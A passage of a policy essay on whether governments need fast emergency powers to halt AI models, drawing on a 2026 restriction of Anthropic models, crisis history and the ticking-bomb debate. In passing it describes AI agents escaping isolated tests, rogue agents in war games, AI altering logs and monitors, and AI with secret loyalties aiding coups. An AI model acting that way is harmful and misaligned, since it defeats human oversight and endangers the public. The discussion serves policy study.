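The letter applied "until further notice" and set no technical standard for lifting the restrictions. Herrera and Nolan reported that officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, but many experts think every current model can be jailbroken in some way. By Tuesday 16 June, the talks had reached an impasse. If officials had held to that demand, the models might never have returned.

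Anthropic eventually trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests from Fable 5 users during ordinary programming. Various agency heads then had to approve the changes one after another. Axios reports that personality clashes and poor communication made the dispute worse. A Commerce Department spokesman defended the pace in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), saying that officials had "worked diligently" in "just two weeks". Two weeks may be fast for a new kind of negotiation involving that many agencies, but that is a reason to agree on the procedure before the next emergency.

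The restrictions ended with conditions that had little to do with the original jailbreak. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models, and that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Some of these promises may well make the public safer. But a company whose main product is offline can't easily refuse such terms, and the talks took place in private. In a letter that Senator Warner's office (2026) published in August, senators accepted that the administration may have had real security concerns, but warned that opaque and improvised decisions can do harm even when an intervention is justified.

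A court would have forced an earlier review. A temporary restraining order issued on 12 June would normally have expired by 26 June. The government would have had to give a reason to extend it, and Anthropic could have presented its tests of other models. The FRONTIER Act would have helped less, because its provisional orders could last 45 days.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The scale has four criteria: how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The first two concern the size of the possible loss (roughly L), and the last two how quickly it could happen (roughly h). Companies have an interest in a lenient scale, and the government would need to test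 jailbreaks itself. But with an agreed scale, officials could have told Anthropic on 12 June which result worried them and what the company had to demonstrate to get its models back.

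## How well people decide under extreme time pressure

The fifth premise of the argument for emergency power is that acting on what people know in the first hours works better than waiting to learn more. That depends partly on how well people decide in a hurry. Psychologists have studied this in experiments, and past crises provide further evidence.

### Speed, stress and mistakes

People generally make more mistakes when they have to answer faster, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. In many experiments on perception and memory, accuracy rises with the time available roughly like this:

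A(t) = λ(1 − e^(−β(t − δ)))

Here A is accuracy above the level of guessing, t is the time allowed, δ is the time before which people can only guess, β is how quickly they improve after that, and λ is the highest accuracy they can reach with the evidence they have. Accuracy therefore rises fastest just after δ. If officials closed half the remaining gap to their best possible judgement every three hours, they would be 94 percent of the way there after 12 hours, and another day and a half would add little unless new evidence arrived. However, the experiments last seconds, and nobody has shown that government decisions follow the same curve.

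Medical experiments come closer to real decisions. In 2016, Dalal ALQahtani and colleagues had 42 hospital doctors in training diagnose eight written cases, and repeatedly told some of them that they were behind schedule. Those doctors spent about 96 seconds on each case, compared with 152 for the others, and got about a third of the diagnoses right, compared with half. In a larger 2014 experiment, Geoffrey Norman and colleagues told some trainees to work quickly and others to be thorough. The quick group took 69 seconds a case and the thorough group 89, but they were about equally accurate. Feeling late may reduce accuracy more than having slightly less time does.

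In 1987, the psychologist Giora Keinan had 101 undergraduates solve multiple-choice problems on a computer with no time limit, some of them under threat of electric shocks. The students under stress more often answered before looking at all the options, and they scanned them less systematically. How students scanned the options was related to whether they answered correctly. Officials in an emergency could make the same mistake by considering only a total shutdown or no action, much as US health officials saw only two choices on swine flu in 1976.

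Stress doesn't always make decisions worse. *Can certain types of decision making be enhanced by stress?* describes an experiment in which police officers went through a stressful situation and then had to decide quickly whether to shoot men in a computer simulation, some of whom were armed. Officers whose cortisol, a stress hormone, rose more made fewer errors. But this is only a correlation, and it may not apply to ministers, because police officers train for that decision and few ministers have ever practised halting an AI model.

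### When quick judgement deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman documented errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied experts who decide well under pressure. They tried to settle their differences and found that they mostly agreed. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concludes that quick expert judgement is reliable only if the situation contains regular patterns and the expert has had long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that such expertise develops only under certain conditions.

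Firefighting meets both conditions. Klein found that experienced fire commanders usually considered only one course of action, imagined how it would play out, and changed it if they saw a problem. They could do this because they had seen many fires and had quickly learned whether their decisions were right. Long-term political forecasting meets neither condition, and experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, so an official who feels certain may not know what information is missing.

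AI incidents seem to meet these conditions only partly. A developer's on-call staff may sort through many alerts and soon learn which were false, so they could get good at recognising familiar problems. But this skill may not carry over to a new kind of failure. OpenAI's staff let a suspicious test continue on 27 June 2026, and didn't learn how serious the problem was until weeks later. A minister would probably face such a decision once or twice in a career, and might never get clear feedback. Outsiders still can't establish whether the order against Fable 5 prevented any harm.

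Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein cite an early twentieth-century doctor who felt patients' tongues to check his hunches about who was about to develop typhoid. He didn't wash his hands, so he infected them and his predictions came true. Similarly, an official who halts a model and then sees no disaster could conclude that the halt worked, even if the alarm was false. After several needless halts, the official might overestimate their own expertise.

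Fixed rules could avoid some of these errors. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared human judgement with statistical or other mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, people did better in eight, and there was no difference in the rest. Rules have the greatest advantage when the signals are either very weak or very clear. An agent reaching the internet from a supposedly isolated test is a clear signal. Designers would need many similar past cases to write rules that interpret weak signals, and AI incidents don't yet provide them.

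### Six days in October 1962

On 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. His advisers met in secret and at first leaned towards bombing the sites. Kennedy said the same day that the United States would certainly destroy the missiles. By 20 October he had chosen a naval blockade instead, and he announced it two days later. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

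The extra days gave the advisers time to find problems with their first idea. The Air Force could not promise to destroy every missile, and Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, objected to a surprise attack by a large country on a small one. They also noticed that they could still bomb after a blockade, but could not undo a bombing. Robert Kennedy later wrote that if forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a different and much riskier course.

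They were also wrong about important facts. The Soviets already had nuclear warheads in Cuba for short-range weapons, which they might have used against an invasion, and about four times as many troops there as American intelligence believed. More days of discussion did not correct those errors, but choosing the less drastic option made them less dangerous.

While the Americans talked, Soviet crews got some of the missiles ready to fire. Secrecy protected Kennedy from public pressure to act, but it also kept anyone outside his circle from checking his reasoning. The blockade could still have led to war, so the peaceful outcome was partly luck.

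### Warnings of missiles that did not exist

Nuclear warning officers have minutes to decide whether an alert is real. In November 1979, computers at the US air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet attack because a test scenario had got into the live warning system. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip made displays show changing numbers of incoming missiles. Both times, officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected no attack. The 1979 check took about six minutes, and some fighter aircraft took off during that time.

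On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and he didn't trust the new system. He had no proof, and later said he had thought the odds that the attack was real were about even. Sunlight reflected off clouds had probably caused the alarm.

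The American officers could check the alarm against independent sensors and had plenty of practice with false alarms. Officials handling an AI incident may lack both advantages. A US Senate report in 1980 counted about 3,700 minor false alarms in 18 months. A cloud company's network records might provide a similar check on an AI developer's own monitors, provided officials knew whom to ask and an intruder or AI agent had not altered both the records and the monitors.

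Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018 shows that officials can learn the truth quickly and still be slow to act on it. At 8:07 am on 13 January, a state employee who mistook a drill for a real attack sent phones across Hawaii a warning of an incoming missile. Officials knew within about three minutes that there was no missile, but they didn't send a correction to phones until 8:45, about 35 minutes later. They had no correction ready and were unsure whether they needed federal permission to send one.

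### Two orders on September 11

On 11 September 2001, within about an hour of the order that grounded all flights, the White House authorised fighter pilots to shoot down hijacked aircraft.

| | Grounding all flights | Shooting down hijacked aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Ben Sliney, the manager running the aviation command centre | The vice-president, who said he had the president's approval |
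| Information needed | That hijackers were using airliners as weapons | Which aircraft hijackers controlled, and where it was |
| Who carried it out | Controllers and pilots using familiar procedures | Fighter pilots, through several levels of military command |
| Result of a mistake | Delays and stranded passengers | The deaths of everyone on board |
| Outcome | About 4,500 aircraft landed safely | The order came too late to use |

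Sliney was on his first day in that job, but he had long experience in air traffic control. He also didn't have to know which planes were in danger, because the order covered all of them.

Between about 10:10 and 10:15 am on 11 September 2001, Vice-President Dick Cheney authorised fighter pilots to shoot down hijacked planes. The last hijacked plane, United Airlines Flight 93, had already crashed at 10:03 after its passengers fought back. The authorisation reached the regional air defence staff at 10:31, but they did not pass it on to the pilots because they were unsure how the pilots should carry it out. A quicker decision at the White House would not have helped, because the military learned of the hijacking only at 10:07, after the plane had crashed.

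Cheney also acted on false information. Officials told him that a hijacked plane was approaching Washington, but they were following the projected path of Flight 93, which had already crashed. Another aircraft that he authorised fighters to engage turned out to be a medical helicopter. The order's late arrival may have prevented the fighters from shooting it down.

An order to pause every isolated test at leading AI developers would resemble the grounding, since officials could give it without knowing which model was dangerous. Destroying a particular model or attacking a foreign server would be more like the shoot-down, because officials would have to identify the target correctly and could not undo a mistake.

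### Evacuating too late and too quickly

The Chernobyl reactor exploded at 1:23 am on 26 April 1986. Soviet officials began evacuating the nearby town of Pripyat at about 2 pm the next day, more than 36 hours later. Its roughly 49,000 residents had spent the first day without an official warning, and some of their children had played outside. Officials were slow to act partly because the plant's managers had reported that the reactor was intact.

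Leaving sooner would have reduced the residents' exposure to radiation, but for many people in the wider region, the danger came from contaminated milk. By 2005, doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 cases of thyroid cancer among people in the affected areas who had been under 18 at the time of the accident, and the milk probably caused a large share of them. A prompt ban on local milk would have been less disruptive than an evacuation and could have protected far more people.

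In March 2011, little more than a day after the earthquake, the Japanese government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres of the damaged Fukushima nuclear plant to leave. Some seriously ill patients spent hours on buses without proper medical care, and at least 50 patients died during or soon after the evacuation. Shuhei Nomura and colleagues studied five nursing homes near the plant and found that residents' death rate after evacuation was about 2.7 times the earlier rate. The rate varied widely between homes, apparently depending partly on how well they had prepared the move and cared for residents afterwards.

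The United Nations' radiation committee has found no health effects among Fukushima's residents that it could attribute directly to radiation. The evacuation may be one reason. But frail patients could probably have stayed indoors for a few days while someone arranged ambulances and hospital beds, as long as staff and supplies could reach them. The government mistakenly treated people for whom moving was deadly like people for whom it was inconvenient. An order to shut down an AI model could similarly do the most harm to a few users, such as hospitals, that need time to switch to something else.

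### Delay has victims too

These examples may make caution look better than it is. People remember Petrov because he was right to doubt the warning. If the missiles had been real, he would be remembered for a fatal delay. As with cyberattacks, emergencies that someone stopped quickly may be missing from the record. Researchers who already favor deliberation may also be more likely to choose the Cuban missile crisis as an example.

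Two US Navy incidents show that crews can err by failing to fire in time or by firing when they shouldn't. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. The crew did not fire back in time, and 37 sailors died. In July 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacking fighter, killing 290 people. Its captain had less than four minutes to decide. Advising captains to shoot sooner, based on the *Stark* alone, could lead to mistakes like the one made on the *Vincennes*.

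The objection is a good reason not to treat famous successes and failures as a random sample. It weakens the experiments much less, because their designers could compare groups of people. It also doesn't affect calculations about a particular delay. In Hawaii, a correction prepared in advance would have helped regardless of what ship captains did in other cases. But the historical cases can't establish that governments should usually wait, and Covid-19 is a strong example of waiting too long.

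### What preparation improves

Some of the best evidence that preparation helps comes from operating theatres. In a 2013 experiment, Alexander Arriaga and colleagues put 17 surgical teams through 106 simulated emergencies, such as a patient's heart stopping. Teams missed 6 percent of the essential steps when they had a checklist and 23 percent when they worked from memory. But the emergencies were of known types, and a checklist would probably help less when nobody recognises the problem.

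Discussing mistakes after an exercise also helps. In 2013, Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples from earlier studies and found that such debriefings improved performance by about 20 to 25 percent on average. To counter overconfidence before a team acts, Kahneman and Klein recommend a "premortem", in which the team imagines that its plan has failed disastrously and each member takes two minutes to write down why. An emergency office could do this before issuing a shutdown order without much delay.

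Communication channels also have to exist before a crisis. In 1962, American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's most important messages, and the two governments set up a direct line the following year. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) recommends similar back-channels for AI crises, along with networks of experts and better information sharing between governments and companies. These recommendations are sensible, but nobody has tested them in an AI emergency.

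Rehearsals can also cause false alarms, as in 1979 and 2018, when tests were mistaken for real attacks. Exercises therefore need clear labels and a system separate from the one that issues real orders.

### Officials rehearse AI emergencies

The US government held its first exercise for an AI security incident in June 2024. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that more than 50 experts from governments and companies took part in the four-hour exercise, which explored how they could share information about threats. In later exercises, players have acted as senior officials who must decide what to do.

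In four exercises that RAND ran in 2025, players responded to a simulated cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They didn't learn that rogue AI agents were responsible until the second round, set a week later. Smith and colleagues found that the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a military conflict, but if an AI system had escaped, they wanted China's help to contain it. They could hardly do both, so acting on a quick guess might have ruled out the right response.

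The players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. They found that the government lacked a detailed plan and a good way to shut down only the dangerous systems. Fear of further attacks made them favour more aggressive action, even when it would be disruptive. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts, so the exercises are limited evidence of how a real cabinet would behave.

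RAND's European branch ran three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, and then a rival model with similar abilities and few safeguards became free to download. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports that without agreed thresholds for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the risks. A threshold agreed beforehand and independent experts might have saved hours, while an emergency power would have solved neither problem.

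An exercise on 21 July 2026 provides some evidence for the other side. Members of two US House committees played the American government in a simulated crisis over Taiwan, against an AI agent trained to imitate Chinese cyber operations. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) reports that they had to decide which networks to defend first and whether moving troops would deter China or make the crisis worse.

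*Red Kraken* describes an exercise run by the think tank CSIS in which an AI agent disrupted ports for three to five days, then shifted its attacks to whatever the Americans had left undefended. The agent tried to gain time by causing delay and uncertainty while American leaders decided what to do. A government facing such an opponent can't wait until everything is clear. But the delay in the exercise lasted days, and much of what CSIS proposes is preparation, such as backups and manual procedures.

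More exercises are planned. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England will include advanced AI in its 2027 test of how well financial firms cope with disruption, and is preparing an exercise on how authorities would coordinate during simultaneous cyberattacks. *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) reports that G7 finance ministers have approved drills for attacks on banks. The communiqué quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7* is vaguer, saying that ministers discussed ways to strengthen their collective preparedness.

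Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that AI company executives, too, are planning for the political aftermath of an AI catastrophe, and that their planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. OpenAI told Curi that its teams also work through a range of scenarios in preparedness exercises.

Most of these exercises show what officials lack more clearly than they show whether practice improves decisions. To find out, organisers could give some teams a prepared plan and others none, as Arriaga and colleagues did with surgeons, and compare their mistakes. They could also start with an ambiguous alert from a developer instead of an obvious catastrophe, and include false alarms so that officials have to practise withdrawing an order. Withdrawal took 35 minutes in Hawaii after officials there knew the alarm was false, and 18 days for Fable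 5.

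## Urgency as an argument for power

The claim that governments have only hours to act resembles the ticking bomb case in moral philosophy, in which police must decide whether to torture a captured terrorist who won't say where in a city he has hidden a bomb. Luban (2005), in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb*, quotes a law professor who put such a case to many audiences after the attacks of September 2001 and saw nearly everyone raise a hand in favour of torture. According to the Prindle Institute (2022), the former British prime ministers Boris Johnson and Theresa May invoked the case before a parliamentary committee to defend the possibility of authorising torture.

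In both the ticking-bomb argument and the argument for government action on AI incidents within hours, a deadline is supposed to justify a power that people would otherwise refuse to grant. Critics have challenged the ticking-bomb argument for decades, and some of their objections also apply to AI.

### What the story assumes

The ticking-bomb story is set up so that the bomb is real and about to go off, the police hold the right person, torture will make him tell the truth in time, and nothing else would find the bomb. In a 1978 essay, the philosopher Henry Shue accepted that torture might in theory be justified under such conditions. But as the law review article *Heaven* explains, he thought officials could never be certain enough that the conditions held.

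Luban examines a real case that supporters of torture often cite. In 1995, police in the Philippines tortured a Pakistani bomb-maker for weeks, nearly killing him, and got information that helped stop an al Qaeda plot to blow up 11 airliners. When they began, they had heard of possible threats to the Pope but knew nothing about the airliners. Luban argues that the plot therefore can't justify their decision to torture him. A bomb with only hours left would also have gone off long before he talked.

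In *Five Errors in the Reasoning of Alan Dershowitz*, Scarry (2004) doubts that officials would recognise the person who had the information. She reports that in the two and a half years after September 2001, the United States detained 5,000 foreign nationals as suspected terrorists, charged three of them with terrorism-related acts and failed to convict two. She also doubts that torture would be the only way to get the information. In one version of the story, officials torture a captured hijacker on 11 September to learn where another plane is heading. Scarry replies that an air traffic controller saw the plane that hit the Pentagon heading for Washington 12 minutes before the crash, but nobody used that information to evacuate the building.

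### How an exception becomes routine

Luban's other main objection is that governments don't make one-off decisions. A government that wants to torture people only in emergencies still needs trained interrogators, guidelines and someone to judge which cases qualify. The person who makes that judgement is rarely present at the interrogation, and superiors prefer not to know the details. In Israel, interrogators had official permission to use "moderate physical pressure" on suspected terrorists. According to Luban, they were torturing two-thirds of their Palestinian captives by the time the Supreme Court intervened in 1999.

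Even a real deadline doesn't prevent abuse. During Argentina's Dirty War in the 1970s, members of guerrilla cells fled once a comrade had been missing for 48 hours, so interrogators really did have only two days. Many had qualms at first, but by the end some officers were torturing people for amusement. *Hypothetical Torture in the “War on Terrorism”* (2010) describes how, once people accept torture in an imagined case, they start debating how serious a danger must be to justify it, and tend to conclude that terrorism is serious enough.

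Alan Dershowitz, the law professor who asked for a show of hands, agrees with part of this criticism. In *Tortured Reasoning*, Dershowitz (2004) writes that the rare ticking-bomb case was used in Israel to justify a pervasive system of coercive interrogation. But he believes that officials facing a real ticking bomb would use torture whatever the law said. He therefore proposes that they first get a "torture warrant" from a judge, to limit torture to extreme cases and make someone answerable for it. In *Torture Without Visibility and Accountability Is Worse Than With It*, Dershowitz (2014) adds that opponents could challenge an open system of warrants in court, but can hardly challenge torture that officials deny.

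Scarry expects judges to approve almost everything. She notes that the American court that issues warrants for foreign intelligence surveillance had refused one of an estimated 25,000 requests over 25 years. This figure may make the judges look more compliant than they were, because government lawyers can withdraw or rewrite a weak application before the court rules. Still, it is a reason to be wary of relying on a secret court to restrain emergency orders against AI developers.

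### Halting a model is not torture

The assumptions in the ticking-bomb story correspond closely to the five premises of the argument for emergency power over AI.

| Assumption about the bomb | Premise about AI | Why it may be false |
|---|---|---|
| It will go off soon | Much of the harm becomes unavoidable within hours | A thief may have copied the weights weeks ago, or may need months to use them on a large scale |
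| The police hold the right person, and torture will work | Some action available in those hours would prevent the harm | An order to the developer does not reach a stolen copy |
| Nothing else would find it | Only the government can act, and it can neither decide in advance nor use ordinary procedure | Developers can halt their own models, and judges can rule the same day |
| The police are certain of all this | Acting on early information does better than waiting | In July 2026, Hugging Face reported a break-in without knowing whose model was responsible |

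The comparison does not extend to the action itself. Pausing a research model for two days is nothing like torture, which does terrible harm to someone who may know nothing and which many people think is wrong whatever the consequences. "Running the numbers" is a reasonable way to decide about software, though Luban objects to deciding about torture that way. When a needless order does little harm, officials can be right to act on an alarm that is probably false.

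The danger of emergency measures becoming routine also depends on who takes them. If developers routinely paused suspicious tests, they would lose some time and the public would probably be safer. It would be much more dangerous for one official to decide routinely, on secret evidence, which AI systems people may use.

Luban describes how an emergency power can expand. Interrogators are seldom looking for one particular bomb, so a defender of torture may call al Qaeda itself the ticking bomb, and then almost any useful intelligence becomes a reason to torture. Someone could similarly call AI progress a permanent emergency, and officials would no longer have to point to an incident before giving an order.

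### Rules or deference

Lawyers also disagree about how much freedom officials should have when an emergency is real. Holmes argues in *In Case of Emergency* (2009) that urgency is a reason to follow rules. He describes two nurses who rushed in to give his daughter a blood transfusion. One read out the blood type on the bag and the other read out the type on her chart, then they swapped and read both again. They did this even though seconds mattered, because people in a hurry make mistakes. Holmes also cites a study of intensive care units in Michigan, where bloodstream infections fell by two-thirds within three months after the units introduced a five-step checklist.

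Scarry makes a similar argument about governments in *To paraphrase Dr Johnson*. She says that people can deliberate beforehand and build their conclusions into laws and procedures that let them act very quickly. A pre-authorised halt of an AI model would work this way.

A critic might reply that nurses handle the same problem every day, while a new kind of AI incident may not fit any checklist. Holmes answers that a new threat isn't necessarily urgent, because one that will last for decades leaves time to plan. When officials can't write a rule about what to do, they can write one about how to decide. A rule that patients get a second opinion before major surgery is one example. For AI, such a rule could require officials to check whether other public models have the same dangerous ability before they shut one down. They may not have checked this before the order against Fable 5.

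In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), Posner and Vermeule criticise the view that courts should enforce constitutional rights as strictly in an emergency as at any other time. In later work, they argue that judges should almost always defer to the government during emergencies. Their argument depends largely on the claim that the executive is faster and better informed than courts and legislatures.

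Executive action is usually faster, but the financial crisis of 2008 suggests that legislatures aren't always too slow. On 20 September, the US Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets, in a three-page proposal that would have barred courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. The House voted down one version on 29 September, and the Dow Jones index fell 7 percent that day, so the delay did some damage. But on 3 October, 13 days after the request, Congress passed a law with better controls, which added outside oversight and released the money in instalments. Posner and Vermeule, in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, stress that Congress still gave the executive large new powers, as it had after September 2001.

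The executive is also often better informed. But a court that defers to officials benefits from their knowledge only if they are honest about what they know.

### Three uses of urgency

*Manufactured Emergencies* (2020), an essay in the Yale Law Journal, defines a manufactured emergency as a policy problem that officials have fabricated or exaggerated beyond reason. The definition excludes honest mistakes. Officials can also invent a deadline for a real danger so that nobody has time to examine their plans. The table describes three famous cases in which governments relied on urgency.

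| | Reichstag Fire Decree | Internment of Japanese Americans | Gulf of Tonkin resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Fire in the German parliament, 27 February 1933 | Attack on Pearl Harbor, 7 December 1941 | Reported attack on two US ships, 4 August 1964 |
| Time until the government acted | Less than a day | 74 days | 3 days |
| What people learned later | The government had no good evidence of the communist uprising it warned of | Officials had withheld intelligence that contradicted the army | The reported attack almost certainly never happened |
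| How long the powers lasted | 12 years | Nearly 3 years | More than 6 years |

The Reichstag Fire Decree is the fastest and worst of the three. Adolf Hitler had been chancellor for four weeks, and an election was days away. The decree suspended freedom of speech, the press and assembly "until further notice", and it let the police hold people without trial. Police had caught a young Dutch communist, Marinus van der Lubbe, in the burning building. Most historians think he acted alone, though some still suspect the Nazis. Either way, the fire gave the government a reason to guard public buildings that night, and perhaps to look for accomplices, but not to suspend press freedom across Germany indefinitely.

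Defenders of the internment of Japanese Americans argued that it was urgent, but it was carried out slowly. According to The American Interest's *War Stories* (2006), the government held more than 120,000 people behind barbed wire for over two years. The Supreme Court upheld the army's orders in *Korematsu v. United States* in 1944, accepting the military's view that "time was short". Justice Frank Murphy pointed out in his dissent that the army had taken almost four months to issue its first exclusion order and almost 11 months to remove the last people. He thought "leisure and deliberation" had mattered more than speed.

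The first version of the army's report, printed in 1943, contradicted the claim about time. In it, the army said it believed nobody could ever separate loyal people from disloyal ones, so lack of time was not the problem. War Department officials had the passage changed, and the army tried to destroy the earlier copies, but a researcher found one about 40 years later. *Manufactured Emergencies* recounts that in 1984 a federal court threw out Fred Korematsu's conviction because the government had "deliberately omitted relevant information" from its case. This is strong evidence against the idea that judges should defer to officials because officials know more, since these officials hid what they knew from the judges.

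The Gulf of Tonkin case is more complicated because North Vietnamese boats had attacked an American destroyer on 2 August 1964. Soon after a second attack was reported two days later, the commander at the scene warned that many of the reports looked doubtful and suggested a complete evaluation before any further action. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes that night anyway. On 7 August, Congress authorised him to use force in Southeast Asia, with only two senators voting against. Officials had drafted a similar resolution months earlier. Johnson may well have believed in the second attack at first, so the claim could have begun as an honest mistake that officials then left uncorrected because it was useful.

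The same case shows a weakness in Scarry's argument for procedures. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011) explains that she sees the constitutional steps required before a war as a way to make a country "stop and think". Congress did vote in 1964, but its members didn't know about the commander's doubts, so waiting a few weeks would have helped only if someone had told them.

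These cases are famous because they went badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often governments invent deadlines. Six days after the Reichstag Fire Decree, Franklin Roosevelt closed the banks in response to a real panic, and Congress quickly reviewed his action. Even so, the emergency he declared remained in effect for decades after it had served its purpose. According to Bunk, an American history website, a Senate committee in the 1970s found 470 legal provisions that gave presidents emergency powers and four obsolete declarations of emergency still in effect, including Roosevelt's.

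*Manufactured Emergencies* proposes a middle course between strict review and general deference. Judges would normally defer to officials unless a challenger showed that they had disregarded the truth or intentionally bypassed the relevant experts. The essay's example is President Trump's first travel ban in 2017, which a small group of aides wrote without properly consulting the State Department or Homeland Security. Under this rule, a shutdown order that the government's own AI testers had never examined would lose its presumption of good faith. The rule wouldn't have to slow the government down, because the order could stay in force while the court checked the facts.

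### Emergencies as a pretext for taking control of AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove one of the main obstacles to seizing power. People who try to take over a country have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some refuse. AI systems able to do the same work might not refuse. The paper's main concerns are AI systems loyal to a single leader, secret loyalties that testers fail to find, and small groups with exclusive access to the most powerful models.

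A government could use an emergency to get exclusive access to a model by declaring it too dangerous for the public and reserving it for a few agencies. Because this would sometimes be the right decision, it would also make a good pretext. When officials restored access to Mythos 5 for selected American institutions first, their power to stop a model had become a power to choose who could use it, though nothing suggests that they were trying to seize power.

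Emergency laws could let officials stop a model within hours if the stop applied to everyone, including the government itself, because officials have little to gain from that. The laws could require a court's approval before officials took over a model or restricted it to selected users. A president could still abuse the power to stop models, for example by halting the model of a company that had criticised him while leaving its rivals' models running.

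The danger of an AI-enabled coup is also an argument for being able to stop models quickly. If a company's executives or a group of generals were using AI to seize power, someone would need to cut off the system before they succeeded. But if only the president could order a shutdown, no one could stop a president who was using AI this way, so a court or a group of legislators might need the power to order one too.

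### Signs that a deadline is real

*Emergency Claims and Democratic Action* (2015) recommends studying claims that something is an emergency, including who makes them and who accepts them, instead of studying emergencies themselves. Outsiders usually can't observe an AI incident directly, but they can examine what officials say and do about it. A claimed deadline is more believable when:

- **Officials explain what sets it.** They might give the incident's growth rate, or name a fixed event such as a suspect's flight.
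- **The order covers only what can't wait.** Freezing stolen money for a few days fits this description, while deciding who finally owns it does not. The internment order failed badly here, since it led to the removal of small children.
- **Officials show their evidence soon afterwards.** They may have no time to prepare it on the first night, but that excuse gets weaker every day.
- **The order has an end date.** The Fable 5 order had none.

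An end date on emergency powers is a much weaker limit if the person using them can keep extending it. Under a 1976 law, a US national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, yet 31 were active in February 2019. *Manufactured Emergencies* noted in 2020 that Congress had never used that law to reverse a president's declaration. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in 2023, after three years. The Dispatch argues that Congress should put time limits on declarations. These limits would work best if an extension required a vote.

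These signs can all mislead when the evidence is secret. An agency that learned of a planned attack from a spy can't publish its source, and publishing a jailbreak before the developer fixes it would help attackers, so a real emergency could look manufactured. A dishonest official can also fake the signs by inventing a growth rate or releasing selected documents, as the Johnson administration did with the intelligence about the Gulf of Tonkin.

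Officials can partly solve this problem by showing the full evidence to people they don't control, such as a judge or legislators from the opposing party. Those people would need the original reports, including the doubts, because a summary would leave them in the same position as Congress in 1964. When officials issue an order, they could also give a court a record of what they expect to happen, how soon, and how confident they are. The judge could compare the record with events a few weeks later, before deciding whether to extend the order. The government could publish the record once secrecy was no longer needed.
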